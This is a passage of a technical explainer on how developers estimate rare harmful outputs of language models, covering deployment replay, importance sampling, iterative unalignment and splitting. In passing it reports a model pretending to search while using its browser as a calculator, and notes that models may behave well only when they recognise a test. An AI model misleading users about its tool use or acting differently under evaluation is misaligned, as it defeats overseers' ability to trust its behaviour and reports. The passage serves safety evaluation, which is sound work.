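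Requiring agreement between repeated runs can make this problem worse. If each run independently caught 90% of harmful answers, all five runs would catch only 59% of them. Rohlfs and colleagues checked for this with 570 invented cases of obvious failure, and their final judges caught every one. But some types of failure had as few as 12 cases, and catching all 12 is consistent with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%. Subtler failures could also be harder to catch. Reading a random sample of unflagged answers helps only if misses are frequent, because finding no failures in 1,000 answers is still consistent with 3 missed failures per 1,000.

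### Replaying real conversations

Direct sampling also needs prompts that resemble real traffic, but most safety tests use prompts that are unusually likely to cause trouble. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a method that takes prompts from the previous model's traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report the experiments in detail in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

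The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, remove information that identifies the users, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next answer. Automatic judges check it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, help with violent crime and lying about the use of tools. The share of answers showing each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, the researchers apply the same judges to real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

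The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed the final forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

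For comparison, they used OpenAI's existing test, which consists of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. It covers nine kinds of disallowed content. On these nine, across three model releases, the two methods predicted whether the rate would rise or fall as follows:

| | Replayed conversations | Existing test |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 of 13 correct (92%) | 7 of 13 correct (54%) |
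| All changes | 20 of 27 correct (74%) | 16 of 27 correct (59%) |

Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, replay correctly predicted the direction of the larger changes 84% of the time. The 92% figure comes from only 13 cases, so its exact confidence interval runs from 64% to 99.8%. Three of the existing test's six errors on the larger changes concerned extremist content. That test had found no such failures in any of the models, so it could not show a rise or a fall.

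Replay's forecasts of the rates themselves had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast was about 15 or 6.7. That is accurate enough for many decisions, but assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model takes much less computation and gave a slightly better average score for GPT-5.4. Replay came closer than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

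Some forecast errors were large. The worst for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The forecast should then have differed from reality only by chance, but large gaps remained. They suspect the main cause was that they generated the answers with different software from the one that served users. Without this mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is a good argument for testing with the same software and settings that users will get.

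Replay also reduces the risk that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations.

Replaying is harder for agents, because their actions depend on files and websites that change, and an unreleased model acting on live systems could do damage. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original conversation, the code and records of past tool use, a judge model asked to pick the real version was right only about half the time.

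Testers outside OpenAI don't have its traffic, but public conversations can partly replace it. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

### Where replay loses resolution

Even with more realistic prompts, the number of samples limits how rare a behaviour can be and still be measured. OpenAI states that its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, behaviour at that rate would occur 12,500 times a day.

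The threshold for discovering a new kind of misbehaviour was even higher. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice anything that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 sampled conversations. They wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten new kinds, or 0.5% for each. To meet that limit, a new kind must have an expected count of 20 in the sample, a rate of 2.86 in 100,000. At ChatGPT's volume, a new kind of misbehaviour could occur more than 70,000 times a day and still fall below the threshold.

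A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million, but it would occur about 250 times a day at 2.5 billion messages a day. Deliberately searching for prompts that cause failures would find more of them, but Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that such a search does not measure how probable the failures are. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky cases more often and then correcting for the bias, an approach related to importance sampling and other rare-event estimators.

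## Estimating a prompt's harm probability by importance sampling

When a prompt rarely produces harmful answers, nearly every answer sampled from the model is harmless, so counting the harmful ones is an inefficient way to estimate their probability. Importance sampling instead draws answers from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which harmful answers are common. It then weights each answer to correct for how much more or less likely it was under the proposal than under the model. With the same number of samples, this method can estimate a prompt's harm probability even when it is far too low for counting to detect.

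### The estimator

Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the deployed model gives answer $y$ to the prompt, at its real temperature and with its real truncation rule. Let $g(y)$ be the answer's probability under the proposal, and let $h(y)$ be 1 if the judge finds the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The harm probability $q$ is the sum of $p(y)h(y)$ over all answers. A tester draws $n$ answers from the proposal and computes

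$$\hat q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(y_i)\,h(y_i), \qquad w(y) = \frac{p(y)}{g(y)}$$

If the proposal distribution is 1,000 times as likely as the deployed model to produce a particular harmful answer, each sample of that answer gets a weight of 1/1,000 in the estimate.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average for any number of samples:

$$\mathbb{E}_g[w(y)h(y)] = \sum_y g(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{g(y)}\,h(y) = \sum_y p(y)\,h(y) = q$$

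The $g(y)$ cancels only if it isn't zero, so the proposal must be able to produce every harmful answer the deployed model can. Otherwise the estimate is too low on average.

Being correct on average is little help if single estimates vary wildly. Their variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat q) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_y \frac{p(y)^2\,h(y)}{g(y)} - q^2\right)$$

The sum is large when the proposal rarely produces a harmful answer that the deployed model produces comparatively often. The ideal proposal is $g^*(y) = p(y)h(y)/q$, which produces only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the deployed model. Every weight then equals $q$, so the variance is zero and a single draw gives $q$ exactly. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing $q$, so the practical aim is to approximate it.

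### An example with three answers

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible answers:

| Answer | Deployed model | Proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 50% | 2 |
| Harmful answer A | 0.006% | 40% | 0.00015 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.004% | 10% | 0.0004 |

The true harm probability is 0.01%, or $10^{-4}$. If ten draws from the proposal give five refusals, four A's and one B, the weights of the harmful outputs add up to 0.001. Dividing by ten gives an estimate of $10^{-4}$, which equals the true probability. With five A's and no B the estimate would be $7.5 \times 10^{-5}$, and with three A's and two B's it would be $1.25 \times 10^{-4}$.

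The variance formula gives a standard error of about 5% of the true value for 500 draws. Counting would need 3.3 million samples to reach the same standard error.

Real gains are much smaller because a real answer's weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small mismatches at each token can make the weights of long answers differ greatly. For example, if each of 200 tokens is 3% more likely under the deployed model than under the proposal, the weight is $1.03^{200}$, or about 370.

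### A less safe variant as the proposal

Angell and colleagues build their proposal distribution from the model they are testing. They alter the model's internal activity while it writes so that it refuses less often, and they can adjust the strength of the alteration. The model is otherwise unchanged, so its harmful answers should resemble the original's. A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers, but it also makes the altered model's probabilities differ more from the original's, which makes the importance weights more uneven.

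They control the weights in two ways. One is to mix the models at every token, drawing from the original model's distribution with probability $m$ and from the variant's otherwise. The mixture gives each token at least $m$ times its original probability, so no token can multiply the weight by more than $1/m$. The mixture can also produce everything the original model can.

The other is to switch models partway through, so that the variant generates the first few tokens and the original finishes the answer. After the switch, the two distributions are the same, so the remaining tokens don't affect the weight. With $m = 0.5$ and a switch after ten tokens, no weight can exceed $2^{10}$, or 1,024, however long the answer is. This works best when the opening largely determines whether the model complies, because the original has to continue the harmful answer by itself.

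That leaves three settings to choose, namely the strength of the alteration, the share $m$ and the switching point. The researchers use the cross-entropy method, which searches for the proposal closest to the ideal $g^*$. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(g^*/g)$ over answers drawn from $g^*$. The only part of this that depends on the settings is

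$$-\frac{1}{q}\sum_y p(y)\,h(y)\,\log g(y)$$

The unknown $q$ only rescales the sum, so it doesn't affect which settings are best. The researchers estimated the sum by importance sampling too. They generated a pilot batch with randomly chosen settings, weighted the harmful answers in it, and looked for the settings that gave those answers the highest weighted average log-probability. To try another combination of settings, they only had to rescore the same answers. They ran this search on a tenth of the requests and then used the best proposal for all requests to that model.

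### How well it works

The test used the same five models and 313 harmful requests as the experiment with 10,000 samples each. With 1,000 draws from the proposal, most estimates were close to the rates counted in those 10,000 samples. Angell and colleagues report matching the counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and say that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around $10^{-4}$.

The method also worked when the requests were harmless. The researchers asked two models leading questions and estimated how often the answers were sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear) or contained made-up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as counting at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two behaviours.

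The saving is in the number of samples. The saving in computation is somewhat smaller, because both models have to score each answer and the pilot batch also takes computation.

The reference counts are also unreliable for the rarest failures. At a probability of $10^{-4}$, 10,000 samples contain one harmful answer on average, and a count of one is compatible with any probability from 2.5 in a million to 5.6 in 10,000. The comparison also left out requests with a count of zero. A request with a true probability of $10^{-5}$ has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 samples and so being included, and the probability estimated from its count is then $10^{-4}$ or more, at least ten times too high. The agreement is therefore good evidence for probabilities of $10^{-3}$ and above, weak evidence around $10^{-4}$, and no evidence below that.

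Some published estimates are much lower, such as five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. That estimate could be right, or the proposal may have produced only harmful answers that Phi-4 would almost never give and missed the more likely ones.

Liu and colleagues reran the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples per run and averaged five runs:

| Type of request | Harm probability by counting | Importance sampling estimate | Harmful share of the proposal's answers |
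|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.34% |
| Hate or harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 1.88% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.39% |

The estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%, whereas plain counting with the same number of samples would typically have been off by 9%, 7% and 28%. This may be because the proposal gave harmful answers about as rarely as the deployed model did (last column), which left it with no advantage. I wouldn't read the table as a refutation of importance sampling, because Liu and colleagues were comparing it with a method of their own and may not have found the best settings for it. But a tester could end up with an equally poor proposal, and should check how often it produces harmful answers before trusting the estimate.

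### What it requires

The tester needs access to the model's weights to make the variant and compute the probabilities, which rules out most outside testing of closed commercial models. The experiments also covered only single questions to models that don't reason at length before answering. In principle, the method extends to conversations, with another model playing the user and the importance weights of all the turns multiplied together. Each turn would make the combined weight vary more, and Angell and colleagues haven't tested the method on conversations.

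Importance sampling doesn't correct the judge's errors either. It estimates how often the judge would flag the deployed model's answers, including false alarms. A single false alarm can also greatly inflate the estimate, because refusals have large weights. In the three-answer example, a refusal has a weight of 2, so one wrongly flagged refusal among 500 draws adds 0.004 to the estimate, 40 times the true harm probability.

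Such errors are easy to find because a few flagged answers with large weights often make up most of an estimate, and a person can read those first.

### When the proposal fails differently

A more serious problem is under-coverage, in which the proposal rarely produces some of the harmful answers that the deployed model gives. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance in a way that makes the problem clear. If $r$ is the share of the proposal's answers that are harmful, the variance of a single draw, relative to $q^2$, is

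$$\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{y\ \text{harmful}} \frac{p(y \mid \text{harm})^2}{g(y \mid \text{harm})} - 1$$

The $\chi^2$ term measures how much the mix of harmful answers differs between the deployed model and the proposal. In the three-answer example, half the proposal's answers are harmful, so the first term is 1. Answer B makes up 40% of the deployed model's harmful answers but only 20% of the proposal's, and this mismatch adds 0.5.

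Suppose the deployed model can also fail in a third way, C, with a probability of $10^{-4}$. This doubles the true harm probability to $2 \times 10^{-4}$. The proposal produces C only once in 100,000 answers, so C has a weight of 10. A batch of 500 draws will miss C 99.5% of the time, and the estimate will then be around $10^{-4}$, half the true value. In the other 0.5% of batches, one C adds 0.02 to the estimate and makes it about 100 times too high. The estimates still average to the true value over all batches, but their variance is now five times that of counting.

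The batches that miss C also show no sign that anything is missing, because half of their answers are harmful and the weights are similar. Yang and colleagues likewise note that a tester using their method can't use the observed weights to certify that the proposal covers the failures it didn't produce.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this happens in practice. They also used Angell and colleagues' method to estimate the chance that a small story-writing model would produce a toxic continuation. The reference probability was $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$. This time 45% of the proposal's samples were toxic, yet the standard deviation of the estimates over 40 runs was more than twice their average. Counting with the same budget would have varied about as much relative to the true value. But importance sampling returned zero in only 11% of runs, while counting would have done so in about 84%.

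Under-coverage can also appear later, when the developer changes the definition of harm. Liu and colleagues built proposals for stories above one toxicity threshold and then reused the samples for lower thresholds. The error of Angell and colleagues' method rose from 3% at the original threshold to 58% at the lowest, where the estimate was less than half the reference value. The proposal had concentrated on the most toxic stories and seldom produced the milder ones that the lowest threshold included. A developer who decides that partial help with a crime is also harmful would therefore have to build a new proposal.

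### Iterative unalignment

Yang and colleagues try to make the event common without losing any of the ways it can happen. Their method, iterative unalignment, trains a copy of the model to serve as the proposal, which allows more complicated changes than adjusting a few settings. It also doesn't need examples of the failure, which Angell and colleagues' method requires for both making and tuning its variant. Such examples may be hard to get when the failure is extremely rare.

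Until the event has occurred, a yes-or-no verdict is "no" for every sample, so it provides no training signal. The researchers therefore add a surrogate, a score that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely and that the model can be trained to increase. In their example, an agent gains extra permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A surrogate could simply reward the delete command. Many of the resulting samples wouldn't count as the event, because the agent lacked the permissions, but this only wastes samples. A surrogate that ignored some ways of reaching the event would be worse, because it would lead to under-coverage.

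In each round, the current proposal writes a batch of answers, and training then adjusts it to increase the average of

$$S(y) - \lambda \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(g(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)$$

where $S$ is the surrogate and the sum penalises differences between the proposal and the original model at every token. The $\chi^2$ term might seem a more natural penalty, since it appears directly in the variance. But its largest contributions come from answers that the proposal hardly ever gives, so a batch usually misses them. This version of the KL divergence depends mostly on answers that the proposal gives often, and it rises when the proposal concentrates on a few of them.

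The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, changes during training. If $\lambda$ is too low, the proposal collapses onto a few favourite answers, and if it is too high, the event stays rare. The method monitors the effective sample size,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which equals the number of samples when all weights are equal and falls to 1 when a single sample has practically all the weight. When this number drops below a target, $\lambda$ increases. After training, the proposal stays fixed and produces fresh samples for the estimate.

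To check results as low as $10^{-9}$, the researchers chose events whose probabilities they could calculate accurately by other means. Most of these events were a particular token appearing somewhere in the text. The model computes that token's probability at every position, whether or not it samples the token, so even a text without the token helps determine the reference value. The rarest token they tested in 50-token texts had a probability of $4 \times 10^{-9}$, and its reference value had a standard error below 1%.

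The study covered 319 events in GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). The next table shows what it took to get 95% of estimates for GPT-2 Small within a factor of ten of the true value. The first row is an average over ten events.

| Event | Probability | Samples by counting | Samples from the trained proposal | Speed relative to counting, including training |
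|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare token within 50 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,100 | 949 times as fast |
| Three tokens in a set order, within 10 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times as fast |
| Three tokens in any order, within 10 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times as fast |
| Three common tokens in a set order, within 10 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 59 times slower |

Training is worth doing only for rare events. For the sets of three tokens, it became worthwhile once the event's probability fell to somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Events that can happen in more ways were harder to estimate. Three tokens in any order needed several times as many samples as three in a fixed order, even though the any-order event was more likely.

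An estimate within a factor of ten of the true probability can be accurate enough for a decision. At 2.5 billion messages a day, an estimate of $10^{-8}$ with that accuracy means between 2.5 and 250 cases a day, while a test of 100,000 samples that finds no harmful outputs only rules out more than 75,000 cases a day.

The main doubt is whether the results carry over to real harm. The surrogates closely matched the events, since raising a token's probability is the obvious way to make it appear. Nobody has an equally good score for whether a response gives usable instructions for a crime. The errors grew when the researchers used a proposal trained for one token to estimate events that also allowed or required other tokens. The penalty can't fix this kind of mismatch, because it doesn't steer the proposal towards failures that the surrogate doesn't capture. Gemma-2 also had larger errors than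 GPT-2 Small, and current commercial models are far larger than either.

### Extrapolating along a path between two models

Logit path extrapolation also uses a less safe variant but does without weights. It blends the scores of the two models for every candidate token:

$$z_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{less safe}} + \alpha\,z_{\text{original}}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the blend is the less safe variant, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the original model. The tester measures how often the blend complies at several values of $\alpha$ where compliance is still common, plots the logarithm of the rate against $\alpha$, fits a straight line to the points, and extends it to $\alpha = 1$.

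In a test on Qwen 3 4B, this method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than counting. The test used harmful requests that the model hadn't complied with in any of 100 answers, and the task was to identify the ones that did produce compliance at least once in 100,000 answers. The factor of 30 therefore applies to sorting requests into riskier and safer ones, and doesn't show that the estimated probabilities are accurate. The method also beat importance sampling, but only a version in which every answer was drawn entirely from the less safe variant, without the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues use.

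The straight line is an empirical pattern, but there is a simple case in which it should hold. If one token decides between refusing and complying, blending the scores also blends the log-odds:

$$\log \text{odds}(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\log \text{odds}_{\text{less safe}} + \alpha \log \text{odds}_{\text{original}}$$

When a probability is small, it nearly equals the odds, so the logarithm of the rate falls along a straight line. The curve flattens at high rates, so the method leaves out points where the model complies at least half the time.

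The line can be badly wrong if the two models tend to use different words when they comply. Suppose the less safe variant complies with the word "Sure" as often as it refuses, while the original model does so at odds of one in a million against refusing. Both models also comply with the word "Absolutely" at odds of one in 10,000. With 100 samples at each point, the tester sees only "Sure", and the line predicts a rate of one in a million at $\alpha = 1$. The true rate is about 100 times higher, because the original model mostly uses "Absolutely" when it complies.

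In this simple setting, having several wordings can only bend the curve upwards, because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex. A line fitted to the early part therefore ends up too low, which is the dangerous direction for a safety estimate. Importance sampling from the same variant would usually miss "Absolutely" too, but its average over many runs would be right, and more samples would eventually reveal the error. With extrapolation, more samples at the same values of $\alpha$ only make the estimate of the wrong line more precise.

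### One batch for several temperatures

A tester can also use the deployed model itself as the proposal, at a higher temperature. This needs no unsafe variant, and a single batch can provide estimates for several settings. If the batch comes from temperature $T_0$, the weight of an answer for temperature $T$ is

$$w(y) = \prod_t \frac{p_T(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{p_{T_0}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

The tester can calculate these weights from the scores stored while sampling, without running the model again.

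Take the prompt where a single token with a probability of $10^{-6}$ at $T = 1$ leads to harm. At $T = 1.5$ its probability is $10^{-4}$, so 100,000 samples contain about ten harmful answers. The same ten answers then give these estimates:

| Target temperature | Weight of each harmful answer | Estimated harm probability | Samples to see ten by counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 100,000 |
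| 1 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 10 million |
| 0.8 | 0.0003 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 316 million |
| 0.7 | 0.00003 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.7 billion |

Each estimate has the same relative standard error, about 32%, because it rests on the same ten answers.

The batch should come from the highest temperature of interest, because using a batch from a lower temperature to estimate harm at a higher one causes under-coverage. For example, if the harm probability at $T = 2$ is $10^{-3}$ and a tester estimates it from 10,000 answers drawn at $T = 1$, the batch contains no harmful answer 99% of the time and the estimate is zero. In the remaining 1%, one harmful answer with a weight of 1,000 makes the estimate 0.1, which is 100 times too high. Truncation causes the same problem if the batch uses it and the target setting doesn't.

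### Why long answers break it

The method works in the table because only one token matters there. In a real answer, every token adds a term to the logarithm of the weight, and that term depends on which token the model drew. If the terms are roughly independent and each has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the log-weight of an $L$-token answer has a variance of $L\sigma^2$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{L}$.

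*Sharpen Without Search* (October 2026), a paper on improving mathematical reasoning rather than measuring harm, reports how widely importance weights can vary. The researchers wanted samples from a distribution sharpened by sequence-level tempering at $T = 0.25$, and first considered drawing 16 candidate answers at $T = 1$ and weighting them. The random choice of tokens alone gave the log-weights a standard deviation of about 4.6 nats per token. (A difference of one nat means a factor of about 2.7 in the weight.) Over a block of 64 tokens, the standard deviation came to $4.6 \times \sqrt{64}$, or about 37 nats.

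A difference of 37 nats is a factor of about $10^{16}$, but with 16 candidates the usable range is only about $\log 16$, or 2.8 nats. One candidate therefore received almost all the weight, and the effective sample size stayed at 1 from the first block onwards. This failure would not have been visible in the training log. Drawing the candidates at $T = 0.25$ instead removed this source of noise, and the effective sample size was then between 39% and 64% of the number of candidates.

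Changing from $T = 1$ to $T = 0.25$ is drastic, and smaller changes cause less trouble. The noise per token is proportional to $|1/T - 1|$ when the batch comes from $T = 1$. That factor is 3 for the change to $T = 0.25$, so the reported figure implies about 1.5 nats for each unit. If the same ratio held for other settings, the spread of the log-weights would be:

| Target temperature | 4 tokens | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 400 tokens |
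|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 13 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 18 | 37 | 92 |

If the log-weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $s$ nats, the effective sample size is $e^{-s^2}$ times the actual sample size, or 37% of it at $s = 1$ and about 2% at $s = 2$. By this rule, reweighting from $T = 1$ to $T = 0.95$ works for answers of up to about 150 tokens, to $T = 0.9$ for up to about 35, and to $T = 0.7$ for only two or three.

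These limits are rough because the figure comes from models writing solutions to mathematics problems. The correct limits depend on the spread among the harmful answers to a given prompt, which nobody seems to have measured. That spread could be smaller where the wording is predictable, as in a text recited from memory.

Reweighting between temperatures is therefore useful mainly for short outputs, such as a yes-or-no decision, a multiple-choice answer or an agent's choice between two tools. For longer answers, a tester could use the switching idea from Angell and colleagues, raising the temperature for only the first few tokens and sampling the rest at the target temperature, so that only those first tokens affect the weight.

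Even so, a higher temperature is a good proposal only if it makes the harm much more common, as it does when the harm depends on one very unlikely token. The advantage over counting is much smaller for the earlier prompt with ten uneven forks, and there is none for the one with twenty even forks.

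## Estimating it by splitting and by biased Markov chains

Sampling at a higher temperature doesn't help when the route to harm consists of many ordinary choices, as in the earlier prompt with twenty even forks. Splitting works well for such prompts. It divides the route into stages, copies the partial answers that get further than the rest, and continues from those copies. A second family of methods starts from a complete answer and rewrites it step by step until it reaches the event. Both draw their text from the deployed model, so the tester doesn't have to build an unsafe variant.

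### A product of larger probabilities

Let $A_1$ be an event that every harmful answer passes through, $A_2$ a narrower event inside it, and so on down to $A_m$, the harmful answer itself. Then

$$P(A_m) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_m \mid A_{m-1})$$

Suppose there are six stages, and a tenth of the answers that reach each stage pass it. The product of the six pass rates is $10^{-6}$, but each rate is easy to measure. In the ideal case, the tester draws 1,000 independent samples at each stage from the answers that passed the previous one. About 100 of them pass, and the relative variance of the measured pass rate is $0.9/(1{,}000 \times 0.1)$, or 0.009. Over six independent stages, the relative variances add up to about 0.054, which gives a relative standard error of about 23% for the product.

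That takes 6,000 samples. Direct sampling has a relative variance of roughly $1/(np)$, so it would need about 18 million samples to be as precise. The advantage grows as the event becomes rarer. For a probability of $10^{-9}$, nine such stages give an error of about 29% from 9,000 samples, while direct sampling would need about 12 billion.

### Where text departs from the ideal

The calculation assumes that an answer reaches harm in stages. If a single token with a probability of $10^{-6}$ leads to harm, 1,000 partial answers will almost certainly all miss it, and the tester will have nothing to copy. Splitting therefore fails on the prompt where a higher temperature works best.

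The tester must also be able to tell whether a partial answer is getting closer to a harmful one. Judges are designed to assess finished answers, and an answer that opens with "There are several ways" could continue with instructions for a crime or with advice on avoiding one.

Finally, the tester can't draw independent samples from the answers that pass a stage, because only the few that turned up are available. Copying those and letting the model continue produces different endings, but the copies share their beginnings. Subset simulation, which engineers use to estimate how often structures fail, instead starts a Markov chain from each survivor, a random process in which each step depends only on the current state. The chain makes random changes to the survivor and rejects any that would make it no longer pass the stage. Successive states also resemble each other, so with either method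 1,000 samples contain less information than 1,000 independent ones would.

### Weighted ensemble sampling

The method that Liu and colleagues compared with importance sampling is a form of splitting called weighted ensemble sampling, which physicists developed in the 1990s to simulate how proteins bind. It works like this:

1. Start $N$ empty answers to the prompt, each with a weight of $1/N$.
2. Let the deployed model extend each of them by a fixed number of tokens.
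3. Sort the partial answers into groups according to signs of coming harm.
4. Give every group about the same number of places. Fill a group's places by drawing from its members in proportion to their weights, with repeats allowed, and divide the group's total weight equally among the places.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of the harmful ones.

Suppose there are 1,000 partial answers, each with a weight of 0.001. After the first few tokens, 990 look like refusals and ten look like compliance, so the two groups have total weights of 0.99 and 0.01. The method then resamples each group to 500 answers and divides the group's weight equally among them, which gives each apparent refusal a weight of 0.00198 and each apparent compliance a weight of 0.00002. If ten of the 500 apparent compliances end up harmful and none of the apparent refusals do, the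 estimated probability of a harmful answer is $10 \times 0.00002$, or 2 in 10,000.

Direct sampling would need about 25,000 answers to reach the same precision. The relative standard error here is still about 45%, because all 500 compliant-looking answers descend from ten originals.

### What the grouping changes

The estimate is unbiased whatever the grouping. Extending an answer can't introduce a bias, because the deployed model writes every token. Redrawing can't introduce one either. Consider a partial answer with weight $w$, in a group that has total weight $W$ and receives $n$ places. It fills each place with probability $w/W$, and each place carries a weight of $W/n$, so its expected total weight afterwards is

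$$n \times \frac{w}{W} \times \frac{W}{n} = w$$

The rule that formed the groups cancels out. A tester can even change it partway through, as long as it uses only text the model has already written.

The grouping does affect the variance. Liu and colleagues prove that redrawing a group adds $W^2V/n$ to the estimate's variance, where $V$ is the variance of the members' chances of ending in harm. If all members have the same chance, $V$ is zero and which of them survive doesn't matter. A good grouping therefore separates partial answers with different risks, which doesn't require estimating those risks.

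The main danger is a heavily weighted answer that looks harmless but is harmful. In the example, one apparent refusal that turned harmful would add 0.00198 to the estimate, making it about 11 times too high. Adding groups doesn't always help, because each group then gets fewer places. If every group gets the same number of places, doubling the number of groups helps only if it more than halves the variation within groups, weighted by the squares of the groups' probabilities.

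The judge's score for the text so far is the obvious way to predict harm, but it can mislead early on. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, a story that ended above the toxicity threshold of 7 had scored −1.2 after four tokens, −4.1 after eight, 0.7 after twelve and 6.3 after sixteen. (The story was mild for such a high score. It was about a stubborn donkey who wanted to put his head out of a hole "and kick it".) The researchers therefore group partial answers at first by the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while writing, and switch to the judge's score later.

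### The measured gains

Most of the evidence comes from TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. Liu and colleagues estimated the chance of a toxic 20-token continuation for four story openings, using 40 runs with 14,336 partial answers each. The gain in the table is the number of direct samples that one weighted ensemble sample replaces, based on how much the estimates varied between runs. The third column covers the three hidden-state groupings the researchers selected for each opening.

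| Story opening | Chance of toxicity | Hidden states first, then the score | Score only | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Once upon a time, there was a" | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 to 6.9 | 23.6 | 0.2 |
| A girl opens a cabinet | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 to 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| A rhinoceros in a forest | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 to 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Two friends, Ben and Tom | 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.6 to 57 | 1.8 | 0.3 |

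The two largest gains are misleading. The gain of 23.6 is for a grouping whose average estimate was 88% too low. Its runs gave similar estimates mainly because nearly all of them missed most of the toxic stories. The gain of 57 is for one of 32 groupings that the researchers tried on the last opening. None of the 29 groupings left out of the table had a gain above about 2.2 by the same formula.

Choosing the grouping is also hard without knowing the answer. For the first opening, the average over 40 runs was off by more than 30% with 26 of the 32 groupings. Plain counting with the same total number of samples would typically have been off by 28%. The method is unbiased, but, as with importance sampling, an average can stay far too low until a rare run produces a heavily weighted failure.

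Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on one StrongREJECT request from each of six categories, with five runs of 1,024 partial answers. With the grouping that switches from hidden states to the score, the average estimates were off by 6.5% to 35%, and were closer than those from Angell and colleagues' importance sampling in all 12 cases. But the harm probabilities were between 0.17% and 3.8%, where counting harmful answers in as many samples would typically be off by 7% to 34%. The weighted ensemble beat that typical error in only four of the 12 cases. The method therefore runs on models of this size, but it remains open whether it saves any samples there. Nobody has published a test on such models with harm probabilities of one in a million, where the saving would matter.

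The method does have practical advantages. It needs no training, and on Llama a run took 90 minutes, compared with 176 for importance sampling. A tester can also rescore the finished answers under a new definition of harm. Lowering the toxicity threshold made importance sampling far less accurate, but the error of one hidden-state grouping stayed below 4% in the same test.

### Tilting the distribution

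Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, sample from distributions that favour the event. They start with a score $s(y)$ that rises as an answer gets closer to the event, and define a tilted distribution

$$p_\lambda(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{\lambda s(y)}}{Z(\lambda)}$$

where $p(y)$ is the answer's probability under the deployed model, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the tilt, and $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. (They write the exponent with a minus sign and use both positive and negative values of $\lambda$.)

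For example, suppose the score runs from 0 to 6 and each extra point makes an answer ten times rarer. The event, a score of 6, then has a probability of about one in a million. Setting $\lambda$ to $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, multiplies an answer's weight by ten for each point, which exactly cancels the rarity. All seven scores become equally common, so the event occurs in one sample in seven.

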